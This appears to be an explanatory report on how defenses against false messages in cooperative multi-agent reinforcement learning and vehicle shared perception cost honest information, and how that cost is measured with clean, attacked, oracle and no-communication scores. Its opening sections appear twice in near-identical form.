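# What communication defenses cost cooperative teams, and how the cost is measured

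## What does it mean to defend a team against false messages?

A cooperative multi-agent system is a team of software-controlled agents (players in a game, drones, cars) that work toward a shared goal. Each agent usually perceives only part of the scene, so the agents share information through messages. These messages improve the team's performance, but an attacker who can change a message can influence the agent that acts on it. Researchers have therefore built defenses that make an agent discard or discount some of what it receives. No such defense separates true messages from false ones perfectly, so agents also discard or discount some true messages, and the team may perform worse as a result.

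### Why agents send messages

According to *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), agents have a reason to communicate only when there are several of them and none can see the full state of the environment. In the paper's setting, each agent receives a private observation at every step, then chooses an action that changes the environment and a message that its teammates can read. The message has no direct effect on the reward, so it helps only if a teammate interprets it correctly and acts better because of it.

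The FoodCollector task is a small example of this. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which nine agents of different colors look for food of their own color. Their sensors have a short range, and an agent loses reward at every step for food it has not yet collected. An agent could ignore its teammates and search the field on its own, but it can go more or less straight to its food if it learns what they have seen.

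An agent's policy turns messages into behavior. The policy is a rule, here a neural network, that maps the agent's information to an action. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the agents play many simulated episodes and the training procedure adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Messages enter the network as extra inputs, next to the agent's own observations. Their content may follow a format fixed in advance, such as coordinates, or it may be learned, in which case a message is a string of numbers with no preset meaning. In one of the two methods of Foerster and colleagues, the training signal passes from the receiving network back through the channel to the sending network, so training adjusts the sender toward messages that would have helped.

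In a team of N agents where everyone talks to everyone, each agent receives N-1 messages per step, and the network must combine them. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes the common ways to do this. CommNet, an early system, takes the plain average of the messages. TarMAC weights each message using a signature that the sender attaches. Other systems join the messages end to end so that no information is lost. The choice of method matters when an agent sends false messages. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent steers by the average of the GPS positions it receives, so a single attacker can shift that average a long way by sending an extreme position.

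### Shared perception

Cars face a similar problem when a building at an intersection hides a pedestrian from one car but not from another on the cross street. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) name blocked views and limited sensor range as the main reasons for vehicles to pool their data. Researchers call this practice collaborative, cooperative or collective perception. This report uses "shared perception" for all three.

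## What does it mean to defend a team against false messages?

A cooperative multi-agent system is a team of software-controlled agents (players in a game, drones, cars) that work toward a shared goal. Each agent usually perceives only part of the scene, so the agents send one another messages about what they perceive. The messages improve the team's performance, but an attacker who can change a message can influence the agent that acts on it. Researchers have therefore built defenses that make an agent discard or discount part of what it receives. No such defense separates true messages from false ones perfectly, so agents also discard or discount some true messages, and the team may perform worse as a result.

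### Why agents send messages

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) states that agents have a reason to communicate only when there are several of them and none can see the full state of the environment. In the paper's setting, each agent receives a private observation at every step and chooses an action that changes the environment and a message that its teammates can read. The message has no direct effect on the reward, so it helps the team only if a teammate interprets it correctly and acts better because of it.

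A task called FoodCollector shows this on a small scale. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which nine agents of different colors look for food of their own color. Their sensors have a short range, and an agent loses reward at every step for food it has not yet collected. An agent could ignore its teammates and search the field on its own, but it can go more or less straight to its food if it learns what the others have seen.

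An agent's policy turns messages into behavior. The policy is a rule, here a neural network, that maps the agent's information to an action. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the agents play many simulated episodes and the training procedure makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The network receives messages as inputs alongside the agent's own observations. The messages may follow a format that the designers chose, such as coordinates, or the agents may learn what to send, in which case a message is a string of numbers whose meaning no one specified. In one of Foerster and colleagues' two methods, the training signal passes from the receiver's network back through the channel to the sender's network, so the sender learns which messages would have helped.

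In a team of N agents where everyone talks to everyone, each agent receives N-1 messages per step, and the network must combine them. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes the common ways to do this. CommNet, an early system, takes the plain average. TarMAC weights each message using a signature that the sender attaches. Other systems join the messages end to end to avoid losing information. The choice matters when some messages are false. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent steers by the average of the GPS positions it receives, so an attacker can shift that average a long way by sending an extreme position.

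### Shared perception

Cars face a similar problem, for example when a building at an intersection hides a pedestrian from one car but not from another. *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives blocked views and limited sensor range as the main reasons for vehicles to pool their data. Researchers call this collaborative, cooperative or collective perception, and the plainer term "shared perception" covers all three.

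Vehicles can share raw sensor readings, which keep every detail but need a lot of bandwidth, or lists of detected objects, which need little bandwidth but include the sender's detection mistakes. In 71 of the 106 studies that Wan and colleagues reviewed, vehicles send feature maps, which are a compromise between the two. A feature map is a grid of numbers that a neural network computes from the sensor data as an intermediate step in detecting objects. Each cell describes a patch of the surroundings.

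*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Every vehicle runs its laser scan through the same encoder network and broadcasts the resulting feature map. The receiving vehicle shifts and rotates each incoming map into its own coordinates, fuses them with its own map, and passes the result to a decoder. The decoder outputs a list of boxes, each with a location and scores for what the object might be. The fusion step can be as simple as averaging the maps, as in *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023).

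The structure here is the same as in FoodCollector, except that no agent chooses an action. An agent has its own data and receives N-1 messages, and a network turns all of this into one output. Driving papers call this agent the ego vehicle, and attack papers call it the victim. This report uses "receiver" for both.

### The threat

Sun and colleagues assume that at each step an attacker can change up to C of the N-1 messages a receiver gets, and that the receiver does not know which ones. They call C the attacker budget and assume that it is less than half of the incoming messages, C < (N-1)/2, because hijacking each channel takes effort and because hardware faults, which the same model covers, usually affect only a few channels. In the nine-agent FoodCollector team, each receiver gets eight messages, so at most three can be false. The attacker might intercept messages in transit or break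 into a teammate before it sends them. Encrypting the channel does not help in the second case, and the compromised teammate is hard to find because it can otherwise behave normally.

Other papers define the threat differently. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) let the attacker change each message with some probability, so the number of false messages varies from step to step. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) distinguish attacks that alter existing messages from attacks that inject new ones, and attacks on what a single agent receives from attacks on a broadcast to the whole team. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu and colleagues drop most defenses' assumption that the receiver can trust its own sensor data, because an attacker could shine false signals into its laser scanner. They also allow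 all but one of the vehicles to be malicious. A defense that works against one of these threats may well fail against another, and what the team gives up to use it may also differ.

Studies also differ in how far they let a false message depart from the honest one. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied small perturbations. Their attacker alters a feature map but may not change any number in it by more than a fixed amount. The altered map looks the same as the original, yet the receiver's detector misses real objects and reports ones that do not exist. Sun and colleagues object that such a limit excludes many realistic attacks. Swapping one word in a sentence is a large change by any numerical measure, but a reader can still miss it. They instead let the attacker replace the message with any other, which gives the attacker more freedom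 but also more chances to be caught. In an example from the active-defense paper, a message places the target at coordinates (1,1), where the receiver has already searched, so the receiver has reason to distrust it.

The attacker also has to decide what to put in the message, and the methods differ greatly in the knowledge they need.

A random attack needs none. The attacker draws values from the range that messages normally take, or adds noise to the honest ones.

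Gradient-based attacks usually need a copy of the receiver's network. The attacker uses it to compute how a slight change in each number of the message would affect the output, then moves the numbers in the direction that does the most damage, either in one step or in many small ones. Without the copy, an attacker can train a substitute network and hope that the attack also works on the receiver. Tu and colleagues at first found this almost useless for feature maps, because two networks that do the same job can encode the scene in quite different numbers. It worked much better once they trained the substitute to imitate intercepted messages. Gradient-based changes can also be large. In their active-defense tests, Yu and colleagues use messages whose components lie between -1 and 1, and let one gradient step move a component by 1.

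A false message that stops the receiver from choosing its best action may do little harm if the second-best is nearly as good. Standen and colleagues therefore steer the receiver toward the actions that its own network rates worst. Another approach is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the receiver's falls. This attacker learns by trial and error which messages do harm, and it can plan over many steps. Standen and colleagues point out that such training takes far more computation and yields an attacker fitted to one particular target.

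An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs or trains it against the specific defense in use, whatever method the attacker uses. For example, an attack trained with gradients or reinforcement learning on an undefended team is not adaptive when it is later tried on a defended one. If the defense stops that attack, it may be only because the attacker did not prepare for it.

### Families of defense

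*CP-uniGuard* (2025), which presents a framework for detecting malicious agents, reports that most studies of robust shared perception had dealt with lost messages, delays and position errors, and only a few had addressed hostile team members. Existing defenses for vehicles and game-playing agents fall into a handful of families.

- Voting: the receiver works out a decision from each of many small sets of messages and takes the majority or median decision, as in the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) of Sun and colleagues.
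- Weighting: the receiver estimates how reliable each message is and scales its influence accordingly, as in LUCIA, which *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) lists among the defenses for feature maps.
- Filtering or repairing: a detector flags suspicious messages, and the receiver drops them or tries to reconstruct what the sender meant.
- Sampling: the receiver tries random groups of teammates until the fused result agrees with a reference such as its own view, as in ROBOSAC, the method of Li and colleagues.
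- Training under attack: developers feed the network false messages during training so that it learns to perform well in spite of them.

*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) belongs to the last family. It argues for this approach on the grounds that other defenses often add a step to process abnormal messages without changing how the team communicates.

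A few defenses come with a certificate, a proof that performance cannot fall below a stated level under any attack within the attacker budget. As long as its conditions hold, a certificate also covers adaptive attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. When AME chooses among a fixed list of actions and the winning action has enough votes, the proof guarantees at least the worst reward that the underlying policy would earn from small random sets of honest messages. This limits the damage an attacker can do, but not the performance the receiver has already lost by basing each vote on a small set.

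### How researchers score a team

Episode reward is the sum of the rewards an agent or team collects over a whole task, often with later rewards counting for less. Each task has its own scale, so a loss of ten points can be trivial in one task and severe in another. In FoodCollector, for example, the rewards include penalties for leftover food, while another task may give a bonus for success.

Some tasks can be scored more simply by the number of steps the team takes to finish, where lower is better. In the Predator Prey task of the active-defense paper, five agents that can see only their immediate surroundings must all reach a fixed prey on a ten-by-ten grid. The episode stops at a time limit, so a team that just misses the limit gets the same score as one that never came close. In games against an opponent, researchers often report the win rate, which is the share of episodes the team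 wins, regardless of the margin.

In shared perception, the standard measure of how well a predicted box fits a real object is intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a car fills a rectangle four meters long and two meters wide, and the detector places a box of the right size one meter too far forward. The boxes share six square meters and together cover ten, which gives 0.6. The detection counts as correct at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and as wrong at 0.7, the two thresholds Li and colleagues use.

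Average precision combines precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. A detector that reports only its most confident boxes tends to have high precision and low recall, so average precision summarizes precision over the whole range of recall. When the network labels every cell of a map as road, vehicle and so on, researchers use mean intersection over union, which measures the overlap between predicted and true areas for each class and averages it over the classes.

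All of these metrics are averages, which can hide the errors that matter most. Wan and colleagues argue that current metrics fit poorly with the purpose of shared perception. If a defense discards the only message showing a pedestrian behind a building, average precision over thousands of objects will barely change.

These measures quantify how well a defense protects a team under attack, and most papers on defenses lead with that result. Defenses look less impressive when a defended team is compared with an undefended one and every message is honest. A team may run for a long time without meeting an attacker, while the defense keeps discarding or discounting messages. How much does the team give up for its protection, especially when nobody is attacking?

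## How do defenses come to lose honest information?

A receiver can judge a message only by what it can observe, such as whether the message agrees with other messages or with the receiver's own sensor data. Honest messages can fail these checks, and which ones fail depends on how the defense works.

### Voting over small subsets

AME, the method of Sun and colleagues, is a subset vote. The receiver bases each vote on only k of its messages, where k is the subset size.

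Developers train the network without attackers. At every step, the agent draws k of its N-1 messages at random, and the network chooses an action using only those k messages and the agent's own observations. In use, the agent runs the same network on every possible subset of k messages. In the nine-agent FoodCollector team with k = 2, the eight messages form 28 pairs, so the agent gets 28 proposed actions. If the actions come from a fixed list of moves, it takes the one proposed most often. If an action consists of numbers, such as an acceleration in two directions, it takes the median of each number across the proposals.

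A false message can affect only the pairs that contain it. Each message is in 7 of the 28 pairs, so a single attacker controls at most 7 votes, and so does a single honest teammate. Suppose one agent has seen the receiver's food to the east, and the other seven messages contain nothing about it. Then 7 pairs include that agent's message and 21 do not. When the receiver sorts the 28 proposed accelerations, the 7 eastward ones are at one end, and the median falls among the 21 uninformed ones. The informed teammate shifts the median a few places along the list if those 21 vary, and has no effect if they agree.

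A majority vote gives the informed teammate a better chance, because 7 votes can win if the other 21 are split among other moves. FoodCollector has nine possible moves, counting standing still, so an even split would give each of the other eight two or three votes. But if the seven other messages are blank, the network gets the same input in all 21 cases (the receiver's own observations and two blanks). A network that always picks its top-rated move will then pick the same one 21 times, and East will lose 21 to 7.

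Sun and colleagues designed AME on the premise that honest messages usually overlap and point to similar decisions, and they acknowledge that a small subset size k restricts information sharing. Each message appears in a fraction k/(N-1) of the subsets. A larger k would give more votes to the informed teammate but also to an attacker, so the assumed number of attackers limits k. Small subsets also separate facts that are useful only in combination. If a good decision needs facts from two different teammates, only one of the 28 pairs contains both, and if it needs facts from three, no pair contains them all.

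The median also wastes some information when every message is relevant. In InventoryManager, another task of Sun and colleagues, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers. Each buyer goes to a random distributor at every step, so a distributor sees about 30 requests and reports them to the other nine. The reports are noisy samples of the same underlying demand, so it makes sense to average the honest ones. For large samples from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the median has π/2 times the variance of the mean. Its efficiency is therefore 2/π, or about 64%, so the median of 100 reports is about as accurate as the mean of 64.

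That figure applies to a median over single reports (k = 1). With k = 2 and a network that averages its inputs, the vote is close to a median of pairwise averages, whose efficiency is about 95%. A larger loss then comes from giving too much weight to the receiver's own sample, which enters every vote. A network that averages three samples gives it a weight of one third, and taking the median over all pairs does not change that, although a receiver with ten samples should give its own only a tenth. Under these assumptions, the final estimate has about 1.6 times the variance of a plain average of all ten. The loss in reward is smaller than this ratio suggests, because even a distributor that knew the true demand could not predict which buyers would come next.

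### Weighting by reliability

In ADMAC, the active-defense method of Yu and colleagues, the receiver adds up weighted preferences for each possible action:

v = b(h) + w₁·f(o, m₁) + w₂·f(o, m₂) + …

Here h is the receiver's memory of the episode so far, and o is its current observation. b(h) is a list of numbers, one per action, that the receiver would use to choose an action without messages. Each f(o, m) is a similar list of how strongly message m supports each action, and w is a reliability score between 0 and 1. To convert the totals into probabilities, the receiver raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of the results for all actions.

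Suppose the receiver can go east or west. Its own preferences are 0 for east and 1 for west, and an honest message adds 2 to east, multiplied by the weight the receiver gives the message. With a weight of 1, east leads 2 to 1 and the receiver chooses it 73% of the time. With a weight of 0.5, the totals are equal and the chance falls to 50%. With a weight of 0.2, it falls to about 35%.

A separate network produces the weights. Developers train it after the policy is finished, on a mixture of honest messages, random messages and messages altered by a gradient-based attack. They label a message reliable, regardless of its origin, if it favors the action that the agent would most probably have chosen with all messages intact. Yu and colleagues point out that this rule labels some honest messages unreliable and some false ones reliable. For example, a teammate's accurate report on its own part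 of the map may favor a different action from the one that all the messages together support. The network learns to discount such reports.

Messages that the receiver cannot check are harder to score. The scoring network's inputs are only the receiver's memory, its observation and the message being scored, so the network cannot detect when two teammates' messages confirm each other. A message that contradicts what the receiver has already seen is easy to score. But if a message places food in a corner that the receiver has never been near, an honest report and a well-made false one can look identical, and training cannot teach the network to separate them. At best, the network outputs the share of such messages that were reliable in its training data. If that share was one half, honest messages lose half their weight. The messages that the receiver cannot check are also the most valuable,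 since a report that it can fully check from its own observations contains nothing new.

Yu and colleagues weighted messages instead of removing them, partly because they saw no good way to set a cutoff between reliable and unreliable ones. With weights, an honest message with a poor score keeps some influence, and several poorly scored messages can still change the decision if they favor the same action.

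### Sampling until the results agree

In ROBOSAC, the shared-perception method of Li and colleagues, the receiver first detects objects from its own laser scan alone. It then picks a group of teammates at random, fuses their feature maps with its own and detects objects again. It pairs the boxes from the two results and measures how well they overlap. If the difference is within a set threshold, it accepts the fused result and stops; otherwise, it draws another group. If it uses up its sampling budget, the number of groups it may try, it falls back on its own detections.

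Some honest data goes unused even when the defense works as designed. The receiver sets the group size in advance, based on the share of attackers it expects and the number of tries it can make. With five honest teammates and a group size of three, it ignores two of them in every frame, even when there are no attackers. If the team's membership is fixed, the receiver can save computation by keeping the first group it accepts instead of sampling again, but the same two honest teammates may then stay excluded. A receiver that runs out of tries before accepting a group loses the information from all five.

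The agreement check is also more likely to reject honest teammates when the receiver has missed more objects. Teammates help by revealing those objects, but ROBOSAC treats a large change in the result as a sign of attack. Suppose the receiver can see four cars, and the difference measure is the share of boxes that have no partner in the other result. A group of teammates that reveals one more car produces a difference of 1/5, or 0.2, which passes at the threshold of 0.3 that Li and colleagues normally use. A group that reveals four more cars behind a truck produces a difference of 4/8, or 0.5, and the receiver rejects it.

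A receiver that rejects groups for changing its result too much loses less honest information if attacks change the result far more than honest help does. Li and colleagues assume they do, because the attacks they know of cause many false detections. The threshold then only has to fall between the two. They concede that a future attack might be subtler, and a receiver that lowered its threshold to catch it would also reject more honest groups.

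Another version compares the fused result with the previous frame's output, mainly to save the time needed for a separate detection from the receiver's own scan. That output already includes whatever teammates revealed a moment earlier, so a car that stays hidden behind the truck still counts as a change when it first appears, but no longer does once the receiver has accepted it.

### Testing teammates one by one

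In *MADE* (Malicious Agent Detection; Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), the receiver inspects each teammate separately and keeps all those that pass. For each inspection, it fuses its own feature map with that one teammate's and computes two scores.

The match loss compares the boxes the receiver detects alone with those it detects using the teammate's data as well. It rises when one of the receiver's original boxes moves or the network becomes less confident about it. Because the calculation finds matches for the boxes the receiver already had, a teammate that only adds a hidden car raises the loss little or not at all. This largely avoids the problem with ROBOSAC's check. But the loss also rises when an honest teammate corrects the receiver, for example by lowering its confidence in a box where it mistook a bush for a pedestrian.

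The reconstruction loss measures how poorly a network rebuilds the changes a teammate makes to the fused feature map. Developers train the network to compress and rebuild such changes using only honest examples, so it rebuilds familiar changes well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large error suggests an attack, but an honest teammate can also cause one if it has an unusual viewpoint or sees a kind of scene that was missing from the examples.

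To decide whether a score is too large, the receiver compares it with stored scores from honest teammates. The score's p-value is roughly the share of those honest scores that are at least as high. The receiver removes the teammate if either p-value is at most 2.5%, or if both are at most 5%. This rule, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, is meant to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% per honest teammate.

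The receiver inspects every teammate's message, so a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each honest one adds up. With five honest teammates and independent errors, all five messages pass 77% of the time (0.95^5), and the receiver drops at least one in the other 23% of rounds. The average loss is still only 5% of honest messages, or one message every four rounds. If errors tend to occur together, for example because a strange scene makes several teammates look suspicious at once, the receiver drops honest messages in fewer rounds but loses more in each of them.

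The 5% also depends on whether the stored scores resemble current conditions. On V2X-Sim, a simulated driving dataset, Zhao and colleagues took their honest examples from scenes with two or three vehicles and tested on scenes with four. The combined rule flagged between 5.5% and 7.6% of honest teammates, depending on how strong the attack was. With five honest teammates, those rates would mean losing at least one 25% to 33% of the time. The match loss alone flagged 12% to 15%, so most of the risk to honest teammates comes from that score, and adding the second test reduces it.

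### Repairing messages

Dropping a suspicious message loses all of its content, so Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, try to restore the message instead. Their method, R-MACRL, places a filter between senders and receivers. A detector network gives each message a probability of needing repair, and the filter randomly sends messages for repair with that probability. An honest message that scores 10% therefore goes to repair one time in ten. A second network, the reconstructor, replaces it with an estimate of the original.

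Xue and colleagues anticipated false alarms, so they train the reconstructor on honest messages as well as altered ones. For an honest message, the correct output is the message unchanged. How well this protects honest information depends on whether the reconstructor can tell the two kinds apart. Its training minimizes squared error, so the best output is an average over all the originals that could have led to the message it receives. Messages that are common in training should come through almost intact, but a rare one may come out more ordinary, which is a loss if the rare content was the reason for sending it.

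Repair can also fail on messages that were attacked. In the attacks that Xue and colleagues study, the attacker adds to the original message or blends something into it, so traces of it remain. Yu and colleagues object that an attacker can replace a message entirely. A useful message contains information the receiver does not have, and the reconstructor cannot recover that information once the whole message has been replaced.

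A single filter also fails against an attacker who adapts to it. R-MACRL therefore treats attack and defense as a game. In each round, it trains a new attacker against the current mix of filters and a new filter against the current mix of attackers, then adds both to a growing collection. It trains the filters to maximize team reward under attack. Performance without attackers affects training only indirectly, through the honest messages that the reconstructor learns to copy.

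### Training under attack

When developers train the policy itself on false messages, honest information is lost through what the network learns, not through a component that removes or scales messages. The network gets no signal identifying which messages are false, so it must learn one response to all messages that look alike, honest or false.

Suppose a quarter of the messages that report food to the east are false during training. Following an honest one gains 1 point, and following a false one loses 4, because the attacker has chosen the moment well. Following these reports therefore loses the agent a quarter of a point on average (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25), so the network learns to ignore them. It will keep ignoring them after deployment, even if all of them are true. With a small enough penalty or few enough false messages in training, following the reports would have gained points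 on average, and the network would have kept following them.

The choice of training attacks can also affect how much honest information a defense loses. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* raises the concern that naive training under attack may harm a team's ability to generalize, and it proposes training against an evolving population of attackers instead. This should make the team's defense less dependent on how one attacker behaves. It could also make the agents trust honest messages less, since more kinds of honest message will resemble false messages from training.

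### Overlapping and unique messages

In all of these methods, an honest fact is less likely to be lost when several teammates report it. The table below shows this effect for a receiver with eight honest messages under three of the defenses. The sampling figures apply when the receiver accepts the first group it draws, and the removal figures apply when false alarms are independent and occur at the target rate of 5%.

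| Messages that contain the fact | Subset vote, k = 2: pairs that include it | Sampling: chance that a random group of three misses it | Removal: chance that every message with it is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 28 | 63% | 5% |
| 2 | 13 of 28 | 36% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 18 of 28 | 18% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 22 of 28 | 7% | under 0.001% |

In the subset vote, the fact reaches a majority of the pairs only when a third teammate reports it. Two teammates, like two attackers, reach only 13 of the 28 pairs. The losses in the removal column look milder only because MADE keeps every teammate that passes, while AME and ROBOSAC limit in advance how many messages can shape one result.

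Repeating a report helps it get through some defenses more than others. If the receiver draws a new group of three teammates at each step, a fact known to only one teammate has about a 10% chance of being missed five times in a row. Repetition doesn't help in a subset vote, because the same fact gets 7 of 28 votes every time.

The two tasks of Sun and colleagues are close to opposite ends of this range. In InventoryManager, every distributor samples the same demand, so if a receiver with ten samples loses one, the variance of its average rises by only 11%. In FoodCollector, an agent sends a message when it sees food of the receiver's color. Often only one teammate will have seen it, and if the defense suppresses that teammate's message, the receiver has to search as if it were alone. Yu and colleagues criticize AME for this, saying that its reliance on consensus keeps agents from "getting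 exclusive information". They admit that ADMAC also has difficulty judging messages when each is likely to be unique.

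## How is the lost performance measured?

Some messages matter far more than others, so a count of lost messages does not show how much a defense reduces a team's performance. The loss has to be measured from the team's scores, and one score is not enough. A defended car that detects objects with an average precision of 60% may have lost a lot or nothing, depending on what it would have scored without the defense and what it would have scored alone.

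### Six scores to compare

A fair measurement needs six scores from the same task. Zhao and colleagues reported all six in their 2023 tests of MADE, the defense that inspects teammates one by one, on DAIR-V2X, a dataset from real roads. Each car in the dataset has one teammate, a roadside sensor, which they made the attacker. The scores under attack below are for the strongest of their three attacks.

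| Score | What the car does | Average precision at overlap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended clean | Uses every message, all honest | 64.97 |
| Defended clean | Runs MADE, all messages honest | 60.58 |
| Undefended under attack | Uses every message, including false ones | 27.99 |
| Defended under attack | Runs MADE against the attacker | 59.28 |
| No communication | Uses only its own sensors | 59.43 |
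| Oracle under attack | Removes exactly the attackers | 59.43 |

The oracle is a hypothetical defense that knows who the attackers are. Here it removes the car's only teammate, so its score is also the no-communication baseline.

Three quantities follow from these scores:

- Clean cost = undefended clean − defended clean = 64.97 − 60.58 = 4.39 points.
- Communication gain = undefended clean − no communication = 64.97 − 59.43 = 5.54 points.
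- Retained share = (defended − no communication) / communication gain = (60.58 − 59.43) / 5.54 = 21%.

When nobody is attacking, a car using MADE loses about four fifths of what it gains from the roadside sensor. Zhao and colleagues' headline figure for this dataset makes MADE look much better, putting it within 0.28 points of the oracle under a medium-strength attack. That figure is correct, but the oracle has no teammates left in that comparison, so it is equivalent to a car driving alone.

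Clean cost doesn't show how much performance there was to lose. If messages barely help in a task, any defense appears to reduce performance very little. Even a car that ignored the roadside sensor would have a clean cost of only 5.54 points. Retained share corrects for this, but it doesn't show how large the communication gain is in points, and it is unreliable when that gain is small. An error of half a point in the defended clean score would put MADE's retained share anywhere from 12% to 30%. With a gain of one point, the same error would move retained share by 50 percentage points in either direction.

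Communication gain depends on how researchers obtain the no-communication baseline. Sun and colleagues trained separate agents that never receive messages. Blanking out the messages of an agent trained with them takes less computation, but that agent may never have learned to act without them. Its low score would then inflate the communication gain, and the retained share with it. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu and colleagues use one own-sensors score, from a detector that averages feature maps, as the baseline for five ways of fusing them. If one of the other four detectors does better alone than this baseline, the comparison overstates what that detector gains from messages.

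Under attack, the retained share needs a different ceiling. The attacker's honest data is gone, so undefended clean performance may be out of reach, and the oracle's score is the fairer target. (A defense that repairs messages could in principle beat the oracle by recovering some of what the attacker altered.)

The clean and attacked scores can also be used to estimate how common attacks must be before a defense improves overall performance. MADE lowers average precision by 4.39 points on clean frames and raises it by 31.29 points on attacked ones. If the overall score were a simple average across frames, which is only roughly true, the undefended car would do better as long as attacks affected fewer than about 12% of frames.

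### A worked example: ROBOSAC's sampling budget

The measured loss depends heavily on the choice of ceiling, as a test of ROBOSAC shows. This defense samples groups of teammates until the results agree. In 2023, Li and colleagues gave a receiver five teammates, one of them an attacker, and had it look for groups of three with different sampling budgets. The first column of numbers comes from their test, and the retained shares are calculated from it.

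| Run | Average precision at overlap 0.5 | Retained share, five-helper ceiling | Retained share, three-helper ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest helpers | 81.3 | 100% | – |
| Three honest helpers | 78.0 | 81% | 100% |
| Defended, budget of 7 | 77.3 | 78% | 95% |
| Defended, budget of 5 | 76.6 | 74% | 90% |
| Defended, budget of 3 | 74.8 | 63% | 78% |
| Defended, budget of 1 | 69.8 | 35% | 43% |
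| Own sensors only | 63.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Undefended under attack | 39.7 | below 0% | below 0% |

With a budget of seven, the defended receiver scores 13.8 points more than it would alone. Five honest helpers would have added 17.8 points, and three would have added 14.5. The receiver therefore keeps 78% of the gain when compared with five honest helpers, but 95% when compared with three. The choice of comparison determines whether the defense appears to lose more than a fifth of the benefit of communication or almost none of it.

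The three-helper ceiling fixes the number of helpers at three, so comparing against it mostly measures whether the sampling works. With a budget of one, the receiver finds three honest teammates in 45% of frames and retains 43% of the gain. With a budget of three, it finds them in 77% of frames and retains 78%. This comparison is useful for tuning the budget, but it leaves out what the receiver loses by using only three teammates.

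The five-helper ceiling includes that loss but is too strict, because one of the five teammates is an attacker and even an oracle could use only the other four. The fair ceiling is the score with four honest helpers, which Li and colleagues' table does not include. If that score falls between the scores for three and five helpers, the true retained share is between 78% and 95%.

The table also has no defended run without an attacker, so it does not show the clean cost. A receiver that used only groups of three would presumably score about 78.0 when everyone was honest, which would make the clean cost about 3.3 points. This is an estimate, because the agreement check could reject some honest groups or favor certain kinds of groups.

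Small differences in this table mean little. The paper's tables give scores from 77.3 to 77.9 for what appears to be the same defended setup, so the 0.7-point gap between the defended receiver and three honest helpers could be mostly noise. The undefended score under attack varies more, from 39.7 in one table to 44.2 in another. All of these scores come from a single 100-frame scene, which covers 20 seconds of driving at one intersection.

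### Percentages of recovery

Many papers summarize a defense by how much performance it "recovers", and the word can mean several things. PRBI, the defense that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2026, splits the vehicles into two groups and compares each group's detections with those from the last trusted frame. In one test with five vehicles, two of them malicious, average precision was 80.73 without an attack, 17.02 under attack and 68.93 with the defense, and a vehicle using only its own sensors scored 56.35. From these four numbers one can calculate that the defended vehicle:

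- has 85% of its clean accuracy (68.93 / 80.73);
- has undone 81% of the damage from the attack (51.91 of 63.71 points);
- has kept 52% of the communication gain (12.58 of 24.38 points).

The 52% somewhat understates the defense's performance, because no defense could have used honest data from the two malicious vehicles. The 81% overstates it, since a vehicle that ignored every message would have undone 62% of the damage. This kind of percentage rises with the strength of the attack, even for a defense that saves no honest information. Yu and colleagues claim in their abstract that PRBI restores precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% "of pre-attack levels", but their results section gives the same figures as shares of the lost precision, and the arithmetic matches the results section.

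Improvements over rival defenses are no more informative about how much performance a defense loses. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *GCP* up to 34.69% better average precision than earlier defenses under an attack they designed, but a defense could achieve this whether it lost a little honest information or a lot. A drop from clean performance is also hard to interpret without a no-communication baseline. *GLST* (2026) presents a defense that weights vehicles by three measures of trust. Average precision falls from 0.91 for an undefended team without attackers to 0.67 for a defended team facing four attackers. If a car alone scored 0.50, the defense would preserve a good deal of the benefit of communication, but if the car scored 0.67, the defense would preserve none of it.

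### Team reward or one receiver's reward

Sun and colleagues let the attacker target one agent, to test it under the harshest conditions, and they report that agent's reward. Using this reward can lead to a very different conclusion than using the team's reward, which in FoodCollector is the average over all nine agents.

Suppose a team has nine agents, and false messages make the targeted agent lose 90 points. A defense prevents this loss but lowers every agent's score by 10 points. The targeted agent is far better off with the defense, because it loses 10 points instead of 90. The team's average score falls by 10 points either way, because averaging spreads the targeted agent's 90-point loss over nine agents, while the defense takes 10 points from each of them.

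Other tasks do not dilute the attack's effect in this way. In Predator Prey, every agent must reach the prey, so one misled agent can ruin the score for everyone.

### Rewards without a natural zero

Reporting that a defense lowers performance by 10% makes sense for average precision or a win rate, where zero means that the system detects nothing or never wins. Many rewards in reinforcement learning have no such zero point, so a percentage drop can mislead. In FoodCollector, for example, an agent loses 0.5 points at every step until it has eaten all its food, and an episode lasts 200 steps.

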